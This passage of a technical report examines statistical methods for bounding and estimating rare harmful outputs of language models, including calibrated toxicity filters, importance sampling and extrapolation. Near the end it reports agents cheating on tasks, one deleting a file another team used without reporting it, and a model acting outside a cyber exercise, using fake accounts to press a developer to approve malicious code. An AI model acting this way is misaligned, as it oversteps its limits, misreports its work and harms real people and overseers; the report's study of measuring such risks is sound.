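| Equal weights | 92% | 8 ± 11 | 38% and 40% |
| VaR weights | 88% | −3 ± 11 | 40% and 32% |

The risk reductions are on different scales, so they can be compared only by sign and by size relative to the variation between runs. The version with CVaR weights gives the clearest evidence that a tail objective lowered tail risk, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its responses won on helpfulness less often. The versions with linear and VaR weights show no reliable reduction in the risks they targeted.

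A separate language model judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Five of the seven versions won more often than they lost against Safe RLHF, but many comparisons were ties and the results varied considerably between runs.

### Whether a bound covers the final model

The theorems that accompany these methods do not address whether training on a tail objective lowers a model's tail risk on new data. Zhai and colleagues bound only the training CVaR of their ensembles. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point and that good performance at the trained tail levels carries over to the levels between them, with an error proportional to the spacing. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the true cost distributions and does not account for the error their algorithm introduces by estimating quantiles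 from samples.

A developer can still test the finished model on fresh, independently drawn prompts, with one response to each, and apply the bounds for a fixed system. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply tail-risk control to language models through calibration, which a developer can do after training.

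## How can a tail-risk guarantee be attached to a finished language model?

Bounds that cover a whole class of models are vacuous for large neural networks. The dimension of such a class is at least on the order of the number of weights, so at α = 0.01 a useful bound for a language model with 7 billion weights would need more than 700 billion scored cases.

After training, a guarantee no longer has to cover the whole class of models, because the weights are fixed. The developer only chooses among a few settings, such as 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before each user's message) or five cut-offs for a toxicity filter. If the developer draws a calibration set, which consists of fresh cases not used in training, the bounds for a fixed system apply to each setting. Choosing among 20 settings adds a term of only ln 20 ≈ 3, whatever the size of the network.

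### Calibrating a toxicity filter

Suppose a classifier scores each of a chatbot's replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The chatbot sends the reply if the score is below a cut-off and otherwise declines to answer. The developer can calibrate the cut-off in four steps:

1. Choose a loss, a tail measure and a limit. Here the loss is a human rating of toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0 for declining, and the developer wants CVaR at α = 0.1 to be at most 0.3, with δ = 0.05.
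2. Draw n = 10,000 prompts from the population the chatbot will serve, and record the loss at each of five cut-offs.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on CVaR for each cut-off, using δ/5 = 0.01, so that all five bounds hold together with probability at least 95%.
4. Keep the cut-offs whose bounds are at most 0.3, and deploy the most useful one.

With the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz confidence band on the loss distribution, the upper bound is 0.152 plus 0.848 times the average of the worst 8.5% of sampled losses. For some invented averages, this gives:

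| Cut-off | Average of the worst 8.5% | Upper bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The cut-offs 0.1 and 0.3 pass, and the developer would normally deploy 0.3 because it declines less often. The guarantee covers the population of replies, not each individual reply, so a CVaR of 0.3 at α = 0.1 still allows 3% of replies to have a loss of 1.

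Instead of dividing δ, the developer can test the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can accept an unsafe cut-off only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Each bound can therefore use the full δ = 0.05, which lowers the bound for the cut-off 0.5 to at most 0.29, so that cut-off passes too. Strictest first is a sensible order for a filter because loosening it can only let more replies through. Prompts have no natural order, so a developer comparing them usually divides δ.

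### Choosing a prompt

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Quantile Risk Control* for VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. They prefer a band based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which uses the known distribution of the population share below each ranked loss in the sample, so the band narrows toward the extremes. A truncated version ignores losses below the tail to make the band tighter there.

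In a test on recognizing objects in photographs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the truncated band guaranteed an average CVaR of at most 0.42, compared with 0.97 for a band of constant width. The actual CVaR on test data with the truncated band was about 0.21, so even the best guarantee was about twice the true figure. Like Leqi and colleagues' bound, the band covers many risks at once, so if an auditor later asks about another tail measure, a developer can bound it using the same calibration set.

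Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied these bounds to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. Their main case study used Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion weights, as a chatbot, with 20 candidate system prompts and 3,500 calibration queries. The Detoxify classifier scored each reply's toxicity, and a separate model scored its helpfulness. The goal was to find the most helpful prompt whose VaR at α = 0.075 was at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. This meant that at least 92.5% of replies had to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. With δ divided among the 20 prompts, a prompt would pass even a direct count only if no more than about 6.3% of its sampled replies scored above 0.05.

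The prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded the limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful prompt among those that passed calibration stayed within it. At the 92.5% quantile of toxicity, the first prompt's reply suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster, and the second's was a harmless description of a honky-tonk bar. The framework can also bound CVaR, which would limit the toxicity of the most toxic 7.5% of replies, but the experiments covered only the mean, VaR, the median and a measure of inequality.

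The guarantee also applies only to toxicity as scored by Detoxify, which was given the replies without the queries. When a user asked how to poison a large water supply, the model replied with an offer to help and a question about what kind of poisoning the user had in mind. The reply contains no abusive language, so a toxicity classifier could easily give it a low score.

Calibration assumes that later queries come from the same population as the calibration cases. Zollo and colleagues relax this assumption when the mix of queries changes but the distribution of losses for any given query does not. They train a classifier to estimate the ratio of each query's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the original one, and keep each calibration case with probability proportional to that ratio. They then shift the band to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

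They tested the method on queries people had written to provoke harmful replies. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083, while the corrected bound was 0.015. The correction is much harder to use for tails. If the ratios are uncertain by up to 0.05, the band shifts by 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. This shift is larger than the whole tail at α = 0.05, so the bound on CVaR would be 1.

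### When the scorer disagrees with people

A developer can't ask people to rate every reply before sending it, so a filter must rely on machine scores. Chen and colleagues' Conformal Tail Risk Control, published in 2025, calibrates such a filter against human ratings. The name refers to conformal prediction, an older technique that calibrates a finished model on held-out data. For each calibration prompt, the language model generates a set of candidate replies, and the filter removes those whose machine score is too high. The loss is the worst human rating among the remaining replies, or zero if none remain. The guarantee therefore covers any rule for choosing among the replies that pass.

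The machine score determines which replies pass, but the loss uses only human ratings, so the guarantee does not require the two to agree. If the scorer often gives low scores to replies that people find toxic, calibration sets a stricter cut-off. The system then declines more often or has to generate more replies to find one that passes.

The method uses the theory of L-statistics, or weighted sums of sorted losses, to compute an upper bound of

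empirical CVaR + z · σ/√n

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and σ² is the sample variance of max(L, VaR) divided by α². In the earlier example, at the cut-off 0.7, σ² is at most 0.26/0.1 = 2.6. The added term is then at most 0.027 and the upper bound at most 0.29. This cut-off now passes, although it failed clearly with the confidence band.

This bound is tighter because it covers a single risk and relies on a normal approximation. Its 95% confidence is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, and the bound can fail badly when the tail contains few cases. If a system with a CVaR of 1 shows no failures in the calibration set, the empirical CVaR and σ are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero. At α = 0.001, this can happen in 37% of samples of 1,000 cases.

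Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* on three classification tasks, with 200 calibration cases, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. It met the CVaR limit in about 84% of runs, below the 90% target. However, the test estimated the true CVaR from 500 test cases. Random variation in those cases would reduce even an exact method's success rate to about 86%, so the normal approximation probably accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

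Shi and colleagues also propose a bound that is valid at any sample size. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If the loss distribution is continuous, every way of distributing a given number of test losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method draws many arrangements, moves each test loss to the top of its interval and computes the CVaR of each arrangement. The upper bound is the (1 − δ)-quantile of these CVaRs. With this bound, the test CVaR met the limit in 93% to 96% of runs. Its average distance from the limit was 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the truncated Berk–Jones band.

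Chen and colleagues tested their filter with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from a dataset for studying toxic text. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and set CVaR limits between 0.15 and 0.35, at α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Average CVaR on the held-out prompts stayed below the limit in every setting. The L-statistics method came closest to the limit and needed the fewest generated replies.

However, the experiment used Detoxify's ratings in place of human ones, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and generating replies took less computation as the correlation rose. This tests the correction for disagreement between two related classifiers, but people may disagree with a classifier in ways that the experiment did not reproduce.

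The deployment Chen and colleagues suggest also differs from their calibration. To save computation, the deployed system generates replies one at a time until one passes the filter. Calibration counts a prompt as declined, with zero loss, if all its candidates fail. The deployed system keeps trying on such a prompt, and the reply that eventually passes may be toxic. The guarantee therefore requires the deployed system to decline these prompts too.

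### The cost of human ratings

The Llama 2 experiment used 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each, so it could have required up to 192,000 ratings from real raters. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by combining a few human ratings with many machine scores. Its simplest estimate takes the CVaR of the machine scores on the large set and adds the human CVaR minus the machine CVaR on the small, human-rated set. A weight chosen from the data reduces the influence of an unreliable machine scorer.

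If the human and machine CVaR estimates have a correlation of 0.7 and machine scores are plentiful, the variance falls by about half, as it would with twice as many human ratings. The correlation has to hold in the tail, so a scorer that agrees with people only on ordinary replies helps little. The confidence intervals are again exact only for large samples.

For pass-or-fail losses, *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) gives a test that remains valid for finite samples. The test uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often a machine judge correctly flags failures and how often it wrongly flags good replies, then adjusts the passing threshold for the judge-labelled data.

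Such a correction needs many human labels when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of replies are failures, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of good replies. It flags about 1.09% of all replies, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false alarms. If the estimated false-alarm rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated failure rate has an error about as large as the true failure rate. Estimating the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points would take about 250,000 human-labelled good replies.

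### Guarantees on average

The calibration guarantees above can fail, with probability up to δ, if the calibration set is unlucky. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for CVaR that has no δ. The developer uses separate data to fix the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss to the calibration set, and requires the formula's average value to be at most the limit. With 10,000 cases and α = 0.1, the imaginary case adds at most 0.001, compared with up to 0.027 for the normal approximation.

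Yeh and colleagues call this bound "certain" rather than high-probability, but it applies to the CVaR taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. The true CVaR, averaged over possible calibration sets, is therefore at most the limit. A particular calibration set can still produce a system whose CVaR exceeds the limit, and this could happen roughly half the time if the available cut-offs are finely spaced. Their experiments were on tumour images and battery storage, not language models.

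### Prompts that change over time

A calibrated filter can become unsafe if users change their behaviour or attackers look for replies that it misses. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the cut-off after every round. The algorithm observes the loss L and computes the lifted loss from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, c + (L − c)₊/α, where the threshold c is its current estimate of VaR. If the result is above the limit, the algorithm tightens the cut-off in proportion to the difference, and if it is below, the algorithm loosens the cut-off. A second rule updates c.

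For example, with α = 0.15, a limit of 0.1, c = 0.05 and the step size of 0.05 used in the experiments, a harmless reply raises the cut-off by 0.0025, while a reply with a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.31. If c stayed the same, the cut-off would take about 126 harmless replies to recover.

For any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, the CVaR of the first T losses is at most the limit plus a constant divided by √T. At α = 0.15, with the cut-off starting at 0.5, the published constants bound the excess over the limit at about 15/√T + 110/T. With a limit of 0.1, CVaR could still be 0.26 after 10,000 rounds, and guaranteeing an excess below 0.01 takes about 2.3 million rounds.

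The main constant grows roughly as 1/α². At α = 0.01, the excess is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after about 660 million rounds. For a fixed system, Brown's inequality gives the same accuracy with 205,000 independent cases. The constants allow for the worst sequence, but in the experiments CVaR settled near the limit quickly.

The online guarantee is weaker than an i.i.d. one because it limits only the CVaR of all losses so far, and only after many rounds, whereas i.i.d. calibration limits the CVaR of future replies before the developer deploys the system. Over 10,000 rounds at α = 0.15, a CVaR of 0.1 allows 150 replies with a loss of 1, and all 150 could come in a row. The online method also needs a trustworthy rating after every round, which is hard to obtain if people have to supply it.

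The online guarantee has no failure probability and does not assume that prompts come from a fixed population. It holds even if an attacker sees the current cut-off before choosing the next prompt. The system can always avoid losses by declining to answer, so an attacker may be able to make it useless but cannot push its long-run CVaR far above the limit.

The experiments used Llama 3.2-3B, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. The online method kept CVaR close to 0.1 when toxic candidates became more common and when their frequency jumped unpredictably. A fixed filter, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples with the 2025 method, also stayed safe, with CVaR well below the limit, but it was overly cautious and therefore less useful. The simulated shift made replies with high machine scores more common, and a filter on that score blocks those anyway. A harder test would increase the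 share of replies that people find toxic but the machine scores as safe.

The three tests on language models covered these guarantees:

| Method | Tail levels tested | Strength of the guarantee | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | VaR at 0.075 | At least 95% probability | Future replies to similar queries |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | CVaR and VaR at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 | About 95% probability with a large calibration set | Future replies to similar prompts |
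| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | CVaR at 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 | Every sequence, with an excess that shrinks as 1/√T | The record of replies so far |

Detoxify supplied the loss in all three. The rarest tail in any of them was 7.5% of replies, or about one in 13.

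## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them to occur?

Plain testing takes millions of cases to measure a failure that occurs once in a million replies. A tester can use fewer by sampling from an altered system that fails more often and correcting for the alteration, or by measuring milder or more common cases and extrapolating from them.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that an altered version, called the proposal, gives it. Then

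P(failure) = sum over failures x of p(x) = sum over failures x of q(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The tester can therefore sample replies from the proposal, give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x) and every other reply zero, and average these values. Off-policy estimation in reinforcement learning uses the same kind of weights. A tester with access to a language model's internals can compute the weights exactly, because the model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of one), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply.

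Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and the proposal gives it with probability 0.1. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the proposal, the reply appears about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 13%. Plain testing would need about 560,000 samples for the same precision. The weights work for any average, including the expected excess in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so a tester can also use them to estimate CVaR.

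Now suppose the model has a second harmful reply, with probability 0.0009, that the proposal gives only once in a million samples. The true failure probability is 0.001. In 99.95% of runs, the 500 samples miss the second reply, so the estimate stays near 0.0001, ten times too low, and the standard error looks as small as before. In the other runs, the second reply appears with a weight of 900 and pushes the estimate to about 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. The estimator is unbiased because the rare huge values offset the low ones on average, but it would need about 800 times as many samples as plain testing to have the same variance.

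Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They point out that the weights in a batch of samples can look stable when they are not, because the proposal hardly ever gives the replies with the largest weights. Without those replies, the estimate depends on the assumption that the proposal makes every important way of failing more likely, which the observed weights cannot confirm.

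A tester can keep every weight at or below 10 by drawing a tenth of the replies from the original model. However, only those plain samples can then reveal a kind of failure that the proposal misses. If it does not appear in n total draws, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 30/n, compared with 3/n for plain testing. Importance sampling can make an estimate much more precise, but this safeguard does not reduce the number of draws needed to bound the probability of failures nobody has seen.

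### Tests on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing one reply per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

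Their proposals are versions of each model whose internal activations are shifted to make harmful replies more likely. To keep the weights moderate, they can blend the proposal's token probabilities with the original model's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and use one proposal for every request. Blending ensures that the proposal can give every reply the original can, as the identity requires, but the weights can still be very large. If the original model gets half the blend at every token, the weight of a 100-token reply is only guaranteed to be below 2¹⁰⁰.

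Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the main comparison, they used 1,000 weighted samples per request against 10,000 plain ones. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. In those tests, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

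The brute-force check is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 replies, and the comparison excluded requests with no harmful reply in the brute-force sample, about four in five for Olmo-3-7B. Brute-force estimates for the rare failures that remain are too high. If the true probability is 0.00001, a sample of 10,000 replies contains a failure only about 10% of the time, and the estimate is then at least ten times the true value.

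Some of the estimates are far too small to check by brute force. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². Another model reworded each request 25 times, with no attempt to make it more effective, and the highest estimate among the rewordings of this request was 0.0015. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

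Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion weights. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular tokens. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal by adjusting the model's weights toward a signal related to the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For token events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates with that error can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in ten million.

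### Reaching a failure in stages

A tester can also divide a rare event into more likely steps. If 10% of samples reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, the sixth level has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each stage, the tester generates new samples near the most severe ones so far.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to models accessible only through prompts and replies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they measured the probability of excessively long replies on all twelve models and of repetitive replies on the ten open models. These probabilities are for prompts that a random procedure assembles from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and do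 not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses stages within a reply. It samples only from the original model but gives more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies whose internal representations suggest that a failure is near. Both methods make up for missing samples by assuming that failures have warning signs, so a failure with no milder version and no early signal remains about as hard to find as before.

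### Extrapolating from large losses

Extreme value theory deals with losses beyond the largest in the sample. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u nearly follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. When it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and when it is positive, the tail is heavy. If a fraction r of cases exceeds u, then for any α below r

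VaR = u + (σ/ξ) · ((r/α)^ξ − 1)

CVaR = (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ), for ξ < 1

and CVaR is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. The tester estimates σ and ξ from the losses above u and can then calculate both risks at levels where the sample contains no losses at all.

The results depend heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of losses exceed u = 10, σ is 2, and the tester wants the risk at α = 0.00001:

| Shape ξ | VaR | CVaR |
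|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| 0 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 39.8 | 49.8 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 137 |

With 10,000 cases, 100 losses exceed the threshold. If ξ is 0.2, the usual estimate of it then has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data are compatible with values from about 0 to 0.4. With σ held fixed, CVaR ranges from 26 to 137 over those values.

This uncertainty is at least visible in the fit, but the extrapolation also assumes that the rarest losses follow the same curve as the merely large ones, which cannot be verified from the sample. If ordinary errors produce the observed losses above the threshold u but a separate fault causes the catastrophes, the fitted curve contains no information about that fault. Pass-or-fail losses have no intermediate values from which to extrapolate.

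### Forecasting from a small set of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to extrapolate even when each reply either shows a behaviour or does not. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a random reply shows the behaviour. This probability varies continuously across queries, so the highest values in a small set can be used to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

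The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, if one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 0.1. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, the last forecast would be 0.011. Jones and colleagues fit the relationship to only the ten highest values, and acknowledge that this makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the set. They transform the probabilities and set the generalized Pareto shape parameter ξ to zero instead of fitting it, so the choice of transformation determines the shape of the tail.

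The main experiment tested four Anthropic models on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries per topic. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for the log-normal method.

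Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error from 1,000 queries to 90,000 was 1.2 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large.

Small failure probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.00001 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

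Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any reply that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Jones et al. and Angell et al. both suggest that importance sampling could provide better estimates of elicitation probabilities.

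The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and attackers who adapt to the model would change that distribution. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checked it over only about three orders of magnitude.

### Certificates for harmful outputs

Estimates and forecasts can be wrong in either direction, whereas a certificate is a bound with a stated guarantee. Two recent papers give certificates for harmful replies, and they cover different things:

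| Certificate | Distribution covered | Bound on harm | Reported values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues, search | Random replies to one fixed prompt | Lower, with certainty | 0 to 0.0000013 |
| Nazeri and colleagues, plain sampling | Random replies to one fixed prompt | Upper, from a 95% interval | 0.038 to 0.284 |
| Wang and colleagues | Constructed conversations on one harmful topic | Lower and upper, 95% | Medians from 0–0.071 to 0.721–0.935 |

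Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at each token. Their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds, which it calculates exactly from token probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a valid lower bound even if the search misses most harmful replies. If the activations are a poor guide to harm, the bound may be smaller, but it is still valid.

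Each bound holds for a single prompt, model, maximum length and decoding setting, which controls how random the replies are. On one prompt, changing the decoding setting raised the lower bound from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. In at least three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, so those bounds apply to the use of the listed terms, which is not always harmful.

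The upper bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for a failure probability. They are loose because the limit of 1,000 tokens allowed few replies, between about 11 and 95 judging by the bounds. The tree could also give an upper bound that is certain to hold, which is 1 minus the total probability of the harmless replies found. But lowering that bound to one in a million would require finding harmless replies that make up 99.9999% of the probability, and long replies are usually far too varied for that.

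In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025, revised February 2026), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues certified whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write related queries and connected similar ones in a graph. They defined four ways to draw a conversation at random, such as following a path through the graph or changing direction after a refusal. For each goal and method, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation contains a catastrophic reply.

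DeepSeek-R1 had the highest median interval on cybercrime, from 0.721 to 0.935. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemistry and biology, the median interval was 0.001 to 0.106 with all four methods. These intervals do not bound the rate of harm in real use, because the conversations are not a sample of real traffic. They also do not cover attackers who use other queries. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so about 14 of the 272 intervals for a model could be wrong.

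The certificates use plain sampling within each distribution and make no assumptions about rare failures that would reduce the number of samples needed. With 50 conversations, even a model that never fails would get an upper bound of 0.071 on its failure rate. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure, for each goal and each way of drawing conversations.

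## Do these bounds limit rare catastrophic outputs of AI systems?

A bound on a language model's tail risk justifies concluding that a catastrophe is unlikely only if several conditions hold. The bound has to be small enough given how many times people use the model. The test cases have to represent those the model receives after release, and their results have to be independent. The loss also has to be high whenever an output is catastrophic.

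### A billion queries a day

Suppose a developer certifies that CVaR is at most 0.1 at α = 0.001, and the model answers a billion queries a day. An output then has the maximum loss of 1 with probability at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, by the inequality that converts a CVaR bound into a failure probability. The bound therefore allows an average of up to 100,000 maximal-loss outputs a day.

To certify an average of fewer than one failure a day, the developer has to show that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹, which takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Choosing a different α doesn't reduce the number of tests, because it depends only on α multiplied by the highest CVaR allowed. That product is 10⁻⁹ whether CVaR has to be at most 0.000001 at α = 0.001 or at most 0.1 at α = 10⁻⁸.

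A large developer could generate three billion short replies, since this model produces that many in three days of traffic, but people could not check them all. For agents that work on one task for hours, the same test would cost $3 billion if each run cost a dollar. The developer could instead treat the first three days of real use as the test, but if the true probability of a maximal-loss output were one in a million, users would receive about 1,000 such outputs on the first day.

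Angell and colleagues note that rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a day, but they still call the estimation of rare events "both critical and feasible" for safety evaluations. Their importance sampling method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A similar reduction here would bring 3 billion samples down to between 150 and 300 million, if the altered model missed no important kind of failure.

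The bound permits at most 100,000 maximal-loss outputs a day, and the true number may be far lower. Such an output also need not lead to a catastrophe, since most people who receive dangerous instructions can't or won't carry them out. If one in a million did, 100,000 a day would cause a catastrophe every ten days on average. Testing the model's outputs can't establish this rate, which would have to be estimated from knowledge about users and the world.

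Counting near misses can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a developer counts every attempt by an agent to break into another system, including those that a safeguard blocks. If the safeguard blocks 999 attempts in 1,000, an attempt rate below one in a million implies a success rate below one in a billion. The developer needs 3 million clean runs instead of 3 billion, plus about 3,000 deliberately provoked attempts, all blocked, to support the safeguard figure. With 95% confidence in each part, the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence, assuming the safeguard works as well against real attempts as against provoked ones. A CVaR bound on a graded loss doesn't use the safeguard's block rate. Counting near misses in the loss raises CVaR, which loosens the resulting limit on successful attempts.

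### Harms that are common enough to measure

Some serious failures are frequent enough that tail-risk methods are unnecessary. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

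A hundred independent runs can measure a rate of 62.8% to within about 10 percentage points. Cheating here is a pass-or-fail loss, so the plain failure rate is enough.

Harm to real people can also be this common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of such actions in a run is about 10% to 36%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

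Statistical testing works well for failures like these, and a developer can use it to check whether a new model has fewer of them. But they are far milder than a catastrophe, and using their frequency to estimate that of something much worse requires the same assumptions as any other extrapolation from milder losses.

### What reweighting covers

The mix of queries after release will differ from that in the test. By the dual form of CVaR, a CVaR bound from the test still covers the mean loss after release if no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in the test. Levy and colleagues study CVaR for this reason, to train models that work across subpopulations. They trained image classifiers on worst-case objectives of this type, using ImageNet photographs and a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. On both datasets, these classifiers did better on new data than classifiers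 trained to minimize the mean loss.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's test prompts are in Swahili. The loss averages 0.25 on those prompts and 0.01 on the rest, so the overall mean is about 0.015. The developer certifies that CVaR at α = 0.01 is at most 0.3, which also bounds the mean loss if no prompt becomes more than 1/α = 100 times as common. The developer then launches the chatbot in Kenya, and the Swahili share rises to 60%. Swahili prompts are now 30 times as common as in the test, so the bound of 0.3 still holds. The actual mean loss is 0.154, about ten times the old mean. Multiplying the test mean by 30 would give a looser bound of 0.44.

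This guarantee applies to the mean loss after the change. To bound the average loss over the worst 1% of cases after a thirtyfold change, the developer needs a bound at α = 0.01/30 ≈ 0.00033 before the change, because the two factors multiply. That takes about 30 times as many test cases as a bound at α = 0.01.

The same arithmetic applies to Gray Swan's averages. For a user whose work resembles only one of the 25 scenarios, that scenario is 25 times as common as in the test, so the cheating rate could be up to 25 times the average. If the measured rates are accurate, GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 0.8%, cheats at most 20% of the time in any single scenario. Gemini 4 Neon averaged 8.0%, so its rate in one scenario could be as high as 100%.

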